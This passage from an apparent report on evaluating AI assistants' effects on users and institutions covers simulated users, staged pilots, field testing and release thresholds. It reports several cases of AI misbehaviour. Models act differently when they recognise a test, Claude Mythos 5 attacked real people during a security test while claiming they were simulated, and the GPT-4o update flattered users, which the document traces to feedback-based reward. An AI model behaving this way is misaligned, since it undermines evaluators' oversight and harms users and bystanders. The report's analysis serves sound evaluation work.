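|---|---|---|---|
| Dou and colleagues | 107 | Ratings of nine assistants | Correlations of 0.77 for tutoring and 0.70 for writing |
| Seshadri and colleagues | About 340, in four countries | How often the agent completed the task | Simulation was wrong by 15 percentage points on average for US participants |
| Zhou and colleagues | 451 | Messages, task success and ratings | The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators |
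| Wang and Hu | 50, in the original study | Choices to rely on an answer or look it up | The most accurate of four larger models was wrong by 22.5 points on average |

Only the first of these four results looks encouraging. Much of the conflict between them disappears once we ask separately whether simulators can reproduce what users say, how users rate an assistant, and what happens to users afterwards.

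### What users say

Studies have largely found that, without detailed instructions about a particular person, simulators write like helpful assistants. When GPT-4o played the customer for Zhou and colleagues, 1% of its messages were short and 49% were polite, compared with 29% and 15% for real customers. Simulated customers tended to give their full name, email address and order number straight away, while real ones would often just say they needed help with a return. Dou and colleagues also found that their basic simulators were too wordy and polite.

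Agents succeeded more often with most general-purpose simulators than with people, probably because the simulated customers were more cooperative. When Seshadri and colleagues changed only the model playing the customer, the agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. A developer could therefore report an improvement of that size just by switching simulators.

Simulation can also lead developers to fix the wrong problems. Seshadri and colleagues traced the cause of failure in 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. The agent was at fault in 49% of the simulated conversations but only 24% of those with people. In 62% of the failed conversations with people, the 
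person caused the failure, for example by misunderstanding something or following only part of their instructions. If pupils do the same, the study assistant has to cope with it, and tests with simulated pupils who follow instructions precisely won't show whether it can.

Simulated users match some groups of real users less closely than others. Across six levels of task difficulty, the agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Both groups were compared with the same simulated success rate, 50%. Seshadri and colleagues measured the mismatch by averaging the gap between real and simulated success at each difficulty level. It was 11.7 points for the white speakers and 20.3 for the Black speakers. Among participants aged 18 to 34, the mismatch was 18.9 points for both African American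 Vernacular English speakers and Indian participants, compared with 13.0 for speakers of Standard American English.

Some of that mismatch probably arises because the researchers set each task's difficulty level by how often the agent succeeded in five simulated runs. If the agent failed a task all five times, bad luck may have been part of the reason, so it would tend to do better on that task in any new run, even a simulated one. This could partly explain why simulation was too pessimistic about the hardest tasks (0% success, against 31% with US participants) and too optimistic about moderate ones (60% against 39%). It doesn't explain the gap between dialects, because the tasks for both groups came from the same set.

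More detailed instructions don't always help. Zhou and colleagues gave one simulator a persona based on what they had learned about real customers. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Choosing a more capable model didn't reliably help either.

Simulated users can also be more difficult than real ones. ImpactBench instructed its simulated users to keep pressing after a refusal, which many pupils wouldn't do. How a simulated user behaves depends heavily on its instructions, so a failure rate from simulation reflects both the assistant and the particular instructions used.

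None of the four studies compared a simulated teenager with a real one, which is a further problem for the school. Half of the conversations in ImpactBench therefore depend on a language model's imitation of how teenagers talk.

### How users rate an assistant

Dou and colleagues had people work on maths problems or documents with nine assistants and rate each conversation from 1 to 10. They then ran similar conversations with simulated users and had a language model rate them. With a basic simulator, the model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.61 in tutoring and 0.55 in writing. Adding a profile of the user raised these correlations to 0.77 and 0.70. The profiles covered things like how well the person understood each concept, how long their messages were and whether they asked for clarification.

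One limitation of the study is that the researchers extracted each profile from the real conversation they wanted to simulate. A developer with no users yet has no such conversations, and would have to invent the profiles or borrow them from another product.

Second, the correlations compare averages for 27 groups, such as one assistant on problems of one difficulty level, which hides how much individuals differ. When two people used the same tutor on the same problem, they gave different ratings 85% of the time, and in 35% of cases only one of them reached the right answer. A simulator could predict the group averages well and still fail to identify the pupils whom the assistant serves badly.

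Third, people rated most of the assistants about equally for writing, and only two small models had clearly different ratings. A simulator that could tell those two from the other seven but ordered everything else at random would still reach a correlation of about 0.5. The basic simulator did barely better than that, but the profiles do seem to provide a real improvement.

A correlation also shows only whether simulators and people rank assistants similarly. If people give three assistants scores of 5, 6 and 7, and simulators give them 8, 8.5 and 9, the order matches perfectly but every simulated score is too high. Zhou and colleagues found this kind of inflation. GPT-5.1 overrated the agent's human-likeness by 55% of the scale, and its overall quality by 18%.

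The choice of measure explains much of the disagreement between the studies. The simulators also differed, since only Dou and colleagues based theirs on individual people. The effect of the task is harder to determine. A tutoring session may be easier to imitate than a complaint about an airline fee, but nobody has tested the same simulator on both.

If the developer wants to know whether pupils would prefer one draft of the study assistant to another, a simulator that gets the order right is enough, at least as a first filter. But the developer needs ratings from real pupils to tell the school that they would rate the assistant 8 out of 10. Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers compare many systems by simulation, have people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks, and report whether the ranking stays the same.

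### What happens to users afterwards

There is very little evidence for the third claim. Wang and Hu came closest to testing it, because they studied a decision users make after seeing an AI's answer. In the original study, 50 people saw a question and only the beginning of the answer, such as "I'm certain it's" or "I'm not sure it's". They then chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up themselves. The study produced 15 rates of reliance, one for each combination of five subjects and three levels of certainty.

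People relied on the AI 90% of the time when it sounded certain about college maths, while Mistral Small, the most accurate of the four larger models that Wang and Hu tested, did so 43% of the time. Across all 15 situations, the model's reliance rates differed from the human rates by an average of 22.5 percentage points. Wang and Hu estimate that a second human study of the same size would differ from the first by about 2.5 points. The model's ranking of the situations still correlated with the human ranking at 0.84, so how good a simulator looks can depend on whether researchers compare rankings or the rates themselves.

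Personas had mixed effects here too. When the researchers gave a smaller model a range of personas, its average error fell from 37.8 to 20.0 points, but it became less accurate about how reliance differed between subjects.

Wang and Hu tested only fairly small or old models that anyone can download. A current leading commercial model might do much better. They also cite work in which language models, after reading long interviews with real people, reproduced some of those people's survey answers and results in experiments. But choosing whether to trust one answer is very different from becoming dependent on an assistant over a school year. If an evaluator ran thirty simulated evenings and then asked the simulated pupil how lonely she felt, the model's answer would be a guess about what such a pupil might write. None of these studies compared guesses like that with what happened to real people.

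The manipulation experiments showed that a model's behaviour doesn't reliably predict its effects, so the judge's score can't replace measuring those effects in people. For now, simulation is useful for finding bad replies that are worth studying with people.

### A history nobody can script

A more basic objection to simulated users concerns assistants that adapt to each user. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Require User-Centered Auditing* (2026), a position paper, argues that harms from personalisation arise from how a person interprets an ongoing interaction, and that they change as the person's history with the system grows. Simulated tests tend to assume that evaluators can specify a harm without observing real use, that the harm is the same for everyone in a group, and that it does not change over time.

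Suppose a pupil tells the study assistant in October that she is skipping lunch to lose weight. In March she asks for a revision timetable, and the assistant, remembering the earlier conversation, suggests working through lunch. A judge who saw only the timetable would pass it, and so would a judge who had read the October conversation but didn't know she had since been ill.

The developer could write such a history into a persona and load it into the assistant's memory. This would be worth doing, and the objection is too strong if it implies that simulation can't test memory at all. But someone has to think of the history first, and the dangerous combinations may be ones nobody would think of. ImpactBench doesn't address this problem, because it tests models through an API rather than complete products with features such as memory.

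The position paper rejects having the assistant learn from each pupil what hurts her, because this would place extra work on marginalised users and require them to give up more privacy. The pupil, for example, would have to explain her illness to the software to avoid being hurt by it.

### Assistants that recognise a test

An assistant may also detect that the pupil is simulated. An unusually polite and complete message, or a crisis that arrives exactly on the third turn, could reveal this.

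A model's awareness that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) distinguishes this awareness from its effect. Anthropic reported that in 43% of its automated audit transcripts, its model Claude Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice, up from 32% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. But cheema objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction, so readers can't tell whether to adjust the safety results up or down. For the study assistant, the developer could run more and less realistic versions of the same conversations and compare the failure rates.

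If an assistant behaves better when it suspects a test, a bad score is stronger evidence than a good one. However, ImpactBench cites work suggesting that some models misbehave because they think a researcher wants to see it, and it could not rule this out in its own results.

Failures with simulated users should still count as evidence despite that possibility. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated an incident in which Claude Mythos 5, during a security test at the UK government's AI Security Institute, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. In reconstructions of the incident, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers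 recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. If the study assistant tells a simulated pupil that it understands her better than her friends do, the developer should assume it could say the same to a real pupil.

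## Estimating effects on institutions and society

A systemic effect appears only when many people use an assistant, or when an institution reorganises itself around it. Even a perfect simulation of one pupil in a school of 800 would miss such effects, because it would leave out the other pupils.

Some systemic effects are small individual effects added up. If the study assistant makes each essay slightly more like everyone else's, no teacher could object to any single essay, but an examiner who reads thousands may struggle to tell them apart. Other effects arise because users or their assistants affect one another. Suppose thirty anxious pupils ask for help before the exams, and the assistant advises each to see the counsellor at Monday lunchtime. The advice suits each pupil, but most of them will have to queue. Institutions can also change how they work, as when the head teacher halves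 the counsellor's hours.

### Why multiplication can mislead

The simplest estimate of an added-up effect is:

total effect = number of users × average effect per user

Suppose the developer supplies the assistant to 500 schools, each with 800 pupils, and it leads 0.5% of pupils to stop confiding in any adult. That is four pupils per school, which hardly any school would notice. Across all the schools it is 2,000 pupils, enough to concern a national children's charity.

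The average of 0.5% may be the net result of opposite effects. For example, 1.5% of pupils might stop confiding in adults, while another 1% start confiding in them because they have rehearsed the conversation with the assistant. Then 6,000 pupils would lose an important source of help and 4,000 would gain one, which calls for a different response than if 2,000 lost one and none gained one.

Gains can also come at other people's expense. Suppose a trial finds that applicants with the assistant win university places 5 percentage points more often than applicants without it. Giving it to all 40,000 applicants would not create 2,000 extra places, because the number of places is fixed. The average gain would be zero. Bruno Crépon and colleagues (2013) tested for this problem in a French programme that helped young graduates find work. They varied the share of jobseekers helped in each area, and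 found that the gains came partly at the expense of jobseekers who got no help. The developer could similarly offer the assistant to a quarter of pupils in some schools and to all pupils in others.

People and organisations also adapt. The economist James Bessen found that cash machines helped to cut the number of tellers in an average American urban bank branch from 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004, a fall of 35%. Because branches had become cheaper to run, banks opened 43% more of them in cities, so on these figures the total number of urban tellers fell by only about 7% (13 × 1.43 ≈ 18.6, compared with 20).

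Adaptation can also make an effect larger. If one pupil stops answering a group chat because she uses the assistant instead, her friends carry on without her. But if half of them stop, the chat may end, even for pupils who never used the assistant.

### Predicting on paper and in simulation

An impact assessment is a structured written prediction. The school would record how many pupils see the counsellor now, work out who might behave differently and why, estimate by how much, and compare the result with what would happen without the assistant. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) recommends starting such work with a "theory of change", in which evaluators and the people affected agree on the problem, the goal and the likely alternative. The main weakness is that nobody observes the assistant's actual effects. The prediction depends on the judgment of the people who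 write it, who often want the project to go ahead, and an assessment can satisfy a legal duty even if its predictions are poor.

Forecasts from comparable technologies rest on observation, but they depend on which technology the forecaster chooses. A comparison with pocket calculators suggests that the study assistant will cause arguments about exam rules and then become an accepted part of lessons, while a comparison with smartphones suggests that the school should worry about sleep and friendships. Both comparisons are reasonable, and the evidence to decide between them will be available only once the assistant is in use. Forecasts also depend on when the earlier technology was studied. A forecaster who studied bank tellers in 2004 would have missed the later decline in their numbers, when customers moved to online banking.

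Researchers can also study interactions directly by simulating many agents at once. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine language model agents whose requests could complete up to eight jobs. In one condition, all nine agents in a group saw the same number in their instructions, and in another, each saw a different number. With a model called Sol, 160 of 216 agents requested a resource called A in the first condition and 158 in the second. But none of the 24 groups completed all eight jobs when the agents shared a number, while nine of 24 did when the numbers differed. An evaluator who looked only at the agents' average behaviour would have missed this difference in group results.

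The result also suggests a weakness of the method. Agents that run on the same model and see the same information may all make similar choices, so 800 simulated pupils might form a queue that real pupils would avoid. Differences between simulated and real users also accumulate as agents react to one another's actions. The outcome is hard to check because the simulated society doesn't exist yet.

### One assistant each, or one for the group

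Simulation is more reliable when the agents are themselves the object of study and don't have to stand in for people. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied what happens when several people send their own AI agents to compete for a shared resource. They wrote 77 scenarios in which the agents couldn't satisfy every request in full. In each scenario, they compared a coordinator, a single agent that served every user, with a team in which each user had a separate agent. Only some teams could exchange messages. They usually ran each arrangement 20 times per scenario, with up to five models.

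The table gives average scores for Claude Opus 5 and then Claude Sonnet 5:

| Shared resource | What counted | One agent for everyone | One agent each, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% and 32% | 30% and 12% |
| Queue for software changes | Value of changes released, as a share of the best possible | 92% and 93% | 81% and 78% |
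| Full clinic calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% and 74.2% | 70.5% and 65.3% |

In the fourth setting, agents arranged group meals and trips. The coordinator honoured a particular user's request, such as ordering only a side dish, about twice as often as the teams did.

Part of the problem was that many agents did nothing. In the computing scenarios, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. In the group bookings, the agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the request, but it had the request in view only 47% to 67% of the time when it ordered. The researchers then reran failed bookings with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. With the rule, 73% of the failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46% when they were rerun without any change.

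More communication didn't always help. In the clinic, teams of Opus 5 agents did better when they couldn't message each other (81.0% against 69.5%), perhaps because they could still read shared patient notes.

Paliskara and colleagues designed the scenarios to create conflict, so the scores don't show how often such teams would fail in ordinary use. The gap also depends on design. When the Opus 5 clinic teams received firmer instructions about booking urgent patients, they reached 95.3% and overtook the coordinator, which hadn't received them.

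If each pupil's assistant could book the counsellor, a single coordinator would probably share out the appointments better, but it would have to read about every pupil's troubles. The experiment measured what the group got done and did not account for that loss of privacy.

### Cascades between components

A single assistant can also behave like a badly coordinated group, because different organisations control its parts. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) uses "cascade" for the way these parts affect one another, a narrower meaning than an effect that spreads through society.

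In one example, an employee tells a company's mental health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". One component retrieves her recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and another company's software classifies the combined text as a crisis. A third component supplies a crisis plan, and the language model writes a reply to match. The employer receives a formal report, although the employee may just have been having a bad afternoon.

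Neumann and Singh argue that each part changes what the next one receives, so the combination can do things that no part does alone. Tests of the model leave out the other parts. Tests of the finished product may catch an unnecessary report, but they often can't identify its cause, and no single organisation can see the whole chain. They conclude that evaluators should trace how data and instructions change as they move through the chain.

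The argument is conceptual and includes no count of how often cascades do harm. Much of it repeats Leveson's point about interacting parts. But it exposes a difficulty for hazard analysis, because STPA needs someone who can draw the whole control diagram, and a chain of suppliers may have no such person.

A shared component can also fail at every institution at once. Suppose the filter that triggers alerts about self-harm fails on 1% of nights. If the 500 schools had separate filters that failed independently, about five schools would lose their alerts on a typical night. If they all share one filter, the average is still five, but all 500 lose their alerts together on about one night in 100. A national helpline might be able to cover for five schools, but not for 500. Testing at one school would not reveal this difference, because the failure rate there is 1% in both cases.

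### Utah's acne pilot

Staged release replaces some of this prediction with observation, by opening a system to users in steps with checks between them. In October 2026 Utah let an AI system from the company Nolla Health start issuing first prescriptions for acne to adults. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's plan:

1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it.
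2. For up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly.
3. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or a referral to a clinician.

The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. To move on, the company needs 95% agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* adds that patients have weekly check-ins, and that the company reports patient numbers and outcomes to the state every month.

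This design could detect an AI that often chooses the wrong cream. If physicians would agree with only 90% of its prescriptions in the long run, it has about a 6% chance of reaching 95 out of 100.

A record without serious harm is weaker evidence. By the rule of three, zero cases among 500 patients is compatible with a rate of up to 1 in 167. A reaction that affects 1 patient in 10,000 would have a 95% chance of not appearing among them. In the first stage, physicians can also stop a dangerous prescription, so a clean record is partly due to them.

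The pilot could detect hardly any systemic effects. Five hundred patients are too few to shorten the state's waiting lists, although better access is a main reason for the scheme. The company's medical adviser told KSL that dermatologists could spend more time on problems such as melanoma. They might also find fewer melanomas, if doctors notice suspicious moles during appointments about acne. Checking prescriptions would not show which effect occurred. If the permitted treatments include antibiotic creams, wider use could encourage resistant bacteria over several years, but the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) covers only 12 months.

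Pilots can still reveal how institutions react. In an earlier Utah scheme, Doctronic's AI system renewed existing prescriptions. According to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians were to check the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports heavy repeat use and a call from the state's medical licensing board to suspend the programme immediately. Perhaps as a result, Utah involved members of that board in planning the acne pilot.

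Other institutional changes are unlikely to happen during a pilot because everyone knows it is temporary. A head teacher has little reason to halve the counsellor's hours for an assistant that may be withdrawn in July. To observe that decision, the developer would have to run the pilot through at least one budget round and compare whole schools with and without the assistant. If each group has only a few schools, one popular new counsellor could obscure the assistant's effect.

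### Field testing and ARIA

Field testing falls between a laboratory experiment and a pilot. Schwartz and colleagues describe hundreds or thousands of people using an AI system in a protected test environment, in sessions spread over days or weeks. The evaluators randomly assign users to versions of the system, record the conversations and ask what the users did next. Users choose their own questions, so they may bring up uses that nobody had written a test for.

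The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried a modest version in its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. Reva Schwartz also led the programme's evaluation plan, so the proposal and the trial are not independent. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* that five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot. The tasks were to describe a television series without spoilers, plan a meal and plan a trip. Spoilers stood in for confidential information, so testers could try to extract secrets without putting real ones at risk.

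Each application faced fixed prompts, red teaming and field testing. NIST (2025) published scores for three of them, on a scale where 10 is the greatest risk of invalid or unreliable output:

| Application | Fixed prompts | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

The television guide looked worse in field testing than on fixed prompts, and the meal planner looked much better. The field scores include users' ratings, which the fixed prompts can't supply, but the pattern is the same for the expert annotators' scores alone. A developer therefore couldn't use one standard adjustment to correct fixed-prompt scores for real use. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) cautions that this scoring method describes systems better than it compares them, because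 it doesn't yet handle uncertainty well.

These results are still far from measuring effects on society. After each task, testers filled in a questionnaire on, for example, how likely they were to cook the recommended meal. NIST's *AI Evaluations*, an early description of the programme, set out a plan to give outside researchers the pilot's data so they could develop measures of societal impact. The published scores, however, measure whether the output met the user's requirements. Schwartz and colleagues concede that even feedback from thousands of people doesn't automatically support conclusions about democracy, work or education.

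Later work moves closer to the original proposal. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) presents a test environment for following the same people through repeated tasks to see how effects accumulate. In September 2026, NIST published a manual for planning ARIA-style evaluations. A school could use these methods to find out whether pupils come to rely on the assistant, but the tests would still not cover the head teacher's budget.

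### Acting without a reliable forecast

All this partly supports the objection that nobody can know systemic effects before release, which is Collingridge's dilemma applied to institutions. The objection is largely right about the size of such effects. For example, the developer could not use any of these methods to predict how many of its 500 schools will cut their counsellor's hours.

The school can protect its pupils without that number. It can look for an early indicator, such as someone at a budget meeting citing the assistant's usage figures as a reason to cut spending on counselling. It can also ask pupils who saw the counsellor last year whom they confide in now. Meanwhile, it can keep the counsellor's hours unchanged for two years so that the first steps remain reversible.

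A staged rollout can catch an effect only if each stage lasts longer than the effect takes to appear. Utah's first two stages could be over in 12 weeks, so a harm that takes six months to appear would emerge in the third stage, when a physician checks only a tenth of the ordinary cases. If the developer expands from one school to 500 over a single summer, an indicator that takes a year to appear at the first school will appear only after the other schools have been added.

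A deployment is reversible only if the people involved can also go back to how things were. The school can turn the assistant off in a minute, but a counsellor who has taken another job may not return, and a pupil can't easily recover a year of lost friendships.

Early indicators are least useful for effects that occur only at full scale. A pilot in ten schools won't reveal that the advantage in university admissions disappears once every applicant has the assistant, or what happens when the shared filter fails in every school at once. The developer can still anticipate both with simple reasoning, and can prepare for the second by giving schools a backup filter from a different supplier.

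## Deciding whether to release

Suppose the study assistant's developer has finished its tests. In 200 test conversations where a pupil disclosed something serious, the assistant failed to alert the duty adult 14 times, a miss rate of 7%. The school now has to decide whether to release the assistant in September. Before it can use the miss rate to make that decision, somebody has to decide how many missed alerts are acceptable.

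### One result, two thresholds

Choosing that limit is a value judgement, as Weidinger and colleagues point out, and two people at the school might choose differently.

The counsellor proposes a limit of 1%, which the assistant fails to meet. A pupil who tells a school service that she is in danger can reasonably expect an adult to hear about it, and the school wouldn't keep a member of staff who forgot to pass on one disclosure in fourteen.

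The developer proposes requiring the assistant to do better than whatever pupils would use without it. Many would confide in a phone chatbot that alerts nobody at the school. An assistant that alerts an adult 93% of the time easily meets this standard.

More testing wouldn't settle the disagreement. The 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 4% to 11%, and anywhere in that range the assistant fails the counsellor's test and passes the developer's. Better data on what these pupils would do without the assistant might not settle it either. If 40 in 100 would have told a parent or teacher, the comparison becomes 93 against 40, and the assistant still passes the developer's test.

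But the developer also chose what to compare the assistant with, and a chatbot that alerts nobody is very easy to improve on. The school could instead compare the assistant with paying the counsellor to work two more evenings a week, and the assistant might be the worse option.

### Where a threshold gets its authority

Expert judgement can inform the decision to release. A school counsellor, for example, knows better than the developer what can happen when an assistant misses a pupil's disclosure. But experts disagree, even about single replies. Before one release, OpenAI had 170 physicians and psychologists review more than 1,800 responses to mental health situations. The newsletter Platformer reports that bad responses fell by 39% to 52% compared with GPT-4o, but that the experts didn't always reach a consensus. Expertise also doesn't settle how much privacy pupils should give up to reduce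 missed alerts.

A law or regulator can set a threshold that applies to everyone, and voters can hold someone responsible for it. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, for example, treats a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of death as the most that an industry should normally impose on members of the public, and 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those figures, companies must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Laws on AI are rarely so specific. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that exploit people's age to distort their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm, but it sets no figure for "significant".

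Public deliberation gives the people who bear the risk a say. A panel of pupils and parents could hear from the counsellor and the developer, then decide how many false alerts they would accept to avoid one missed alert. This takes time, and volunteers may not be typical of pupils and parents, though choosing the panel by lot would help.

Comparing release with what would happen otherwise keeps the decision realistic, because withholding an assistant also has consequences. But if this comparison were the only test, a developer could justify releasing almost any assistant when those already on the market were bad enough.

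The school could reasonably combine these sources. The counsellor could estimate the consequences of each kind of error, the panel could choose a limit within the law, and the comparison could show what would be lost by not releasing the assistant. The school should write the limit down before the tests, because if it hears "7%" first, it can pick whichever limit gives the answer it already wanted. Nobody whose contract depends on the result should choose the limit.

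### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a release decision that the company had to make in April 2025 without a threshold for the harm that occurred.

OpenAI had prepared an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT was then running on, that combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and more use of user feedback. The update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons to those already used to score the model's replies during reinforcement learning. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback can favour agreeable replies.

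Before release, the company used four kinds of check:

- Automated tests measured abilities such as maths and coding, as well as chat performance and personality.
- Experienced staff talked to the model at length, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks".
- Safety tests looked mostly for harm by malicious users, but also covered the model's answers on subjects such as suicide and health. A bad result could block the launch.
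- In A/B tests, a small number of users received the new model, and the company compared their ratings and usage with those of other users.

OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B tests seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. Staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time, but no release test measured it. OpenAI researchers were also studying emotional reliance and the model's tendency to mirror users, but that work hadn't become part of the release process.

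OpenAI weighed the good numbers against the testers' unease and launched the update because of the positive signals from users. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

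In its first account of the GPT-4o update, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A few days later it called the launch "the wrong call" and said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process. It would also treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even without precise measurements or when A/B results looked good. It planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and announce small updates along with their known limitations. It had not announced the GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

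### Missing measures or misjudged evidence?

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the testers' judgment. The other possible diagnosis is that OpenAI lacked a test for sycophancy, so it had no results on sycophancy to weigh.

Bayes' rule helps to separate the two explanations:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

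The likelihood ratio is how much more often the evidence appears with a bad update than with a good one. Suppose one update in ten has a serious behavioural fault, so the odds of a bad update are 1 to 9, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of bad updates and 20% of good ones. Their unease has a likelihood ratio of 4, which raises the odds to 4 to 9, or a probability of about 31%.

The A/B result should then have changed the estimated probability of a fault very little. People tend to enjoy flattery, so a flattering model may get good ratings at least as often as a sound one. In that case the likelihood ratio is 1 or more, and the probability of a fault stays at 31% or rises. The thumbs-up data had also helped to train the model, so a test that counted thumbs-ups partly measured what the training had optimised (an instance of Goodhart's law).

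OpenAI lacked a measure, but it also took reassurance from a result that provided almost no evidence on the question. The second error seems more important, because every release process will lack a test for something. A 31% chance of a serious fault would justify delaying an update for a week, though not abandoning it, so that the researchers who already studied emotional reliance could look at it.

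These probabilities are invented, and the argument depends on them. If testers feel uneasy about nearly every update, their unease is weak evidence of a problem with this one. OpenAI hasn't published how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well, so the warning may seem clearer in hindsight than it was at the time.

### What developers now test

By November 2025, OpenAI had added tests for mental health and emotional reliance to its standard review before release. In August 2026 it also began publishing tests for users under 18. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for models that went into ChatGPT that month, includes these shares of acceptable replies:

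| Test | Previous model (June update) | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Under-18s: eating disorders | 63.5% | 80.8% |
| Under-18s: emotional reliance | 93.7% | 92.1% |
| Simulated users: emotional reliance | 98.9% | 96.1% |
| Simulated users: self-harm | 96.7% | 90.1% |

OpenAI built the tests from difficult cases, so the failure rates don't describe ordinary conversations. But the last row shows a statistically significant increase in unacceptable replies about self-harm, from 3.3% to 9.9%. OpenAI released the model anyway, explaining that experiments with real users had shown no increase in undesirable replies. It said it would keep monitoring after launch and investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

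As in the GPT-4o decision, results from users outweighed a warning, but this time the evidence from users was better because OpenAI looked for bad replies directly instead of relying on whether people liked the model. The new score was also still higher than the 85.2% of the version released in May.

The card doesn't give the size of the experiments, so it is hard to judge how reassuring they were. Suppose that 1 conversation in 1,000 concerns self-harm and that 1% of those contain a bad reply. An experiment with 100,000 conversations would include about 100 on self-harm, and about one of those would contain a bad reply. If the true rate tripled, there would be about three, which could easily be chance. A much larger experiment could detect the change.

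In the card, OpenAI also judges the new model mainly by comparing it with earlier ones, which means small losses can add up. On the emotional reliance test for under-18s, the share of unacceptable replies rose from 5.6% in May to 6.3% in June and 7.9% in August, and OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between the versions. The rise may well be noise. But if each release only has to be statistically indistinguishable from the last, scores can decline for years without any release failing, which a fixed minimum score would prevent.

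A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that the company's next model did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories for under-18s, including emotional reliance. Some of these categories have stricter limits for teenagers than for adults. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the card for an October update, adds results from MentalHealthBench, which covers emergencies as well as the wider range of conversations people have about their mental health. More than 80 licensed mental health experts helped develop it, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026).

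OpenAI's most formal thresholds apply to risks other than sociotechnical ones. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement as the capabilities the company tracks. A model that reaches a defined level in any of these gets stronger safeguards. OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked capabilities in April 2025 and now handles it through its rules for models and users.

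Anthropic makes a similar division. Its *System Card* (2026), published in September for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, includes user wellbeing in a set of safety tests before release, while the company's formal thresholds concern dangers such as weapons and automated AI research. The safety tests examine how the model handles users' requests, and Anthropic describes the results as mixed compared with the previous model, Mythos 5.

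Even formal thresholds can be vague. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of Anthropic's November card, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that the company gathers a lot of data and then decides by feel whether a model has crossed a threshold. Mowshowitz thinks most of the decisions are good, but wants to know what score would have crossed the next threshold for biological risk.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, the policy that links dangerous capabilities to safeguards. The threshold applies to models that people could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour, causing severe harm on a large scale. The company judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the threshold. Google DeepMind's manipulation experiments on that model provide evidence from human participants for this kind of decision.

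Human participants contribute to the other companies' release decisions in different ways. OpenAI's online experiments with real users helped to justify the August release. Anthropic's November card includes a biological exercise in which 13 of 16 participants in one scenario said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. The scores that OpenAI and Anthropic publish for emotional reliance and wellbeing come mostly from judging the models' replies, so they don't show whether anyone became dependent.

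### Who should evaluate what

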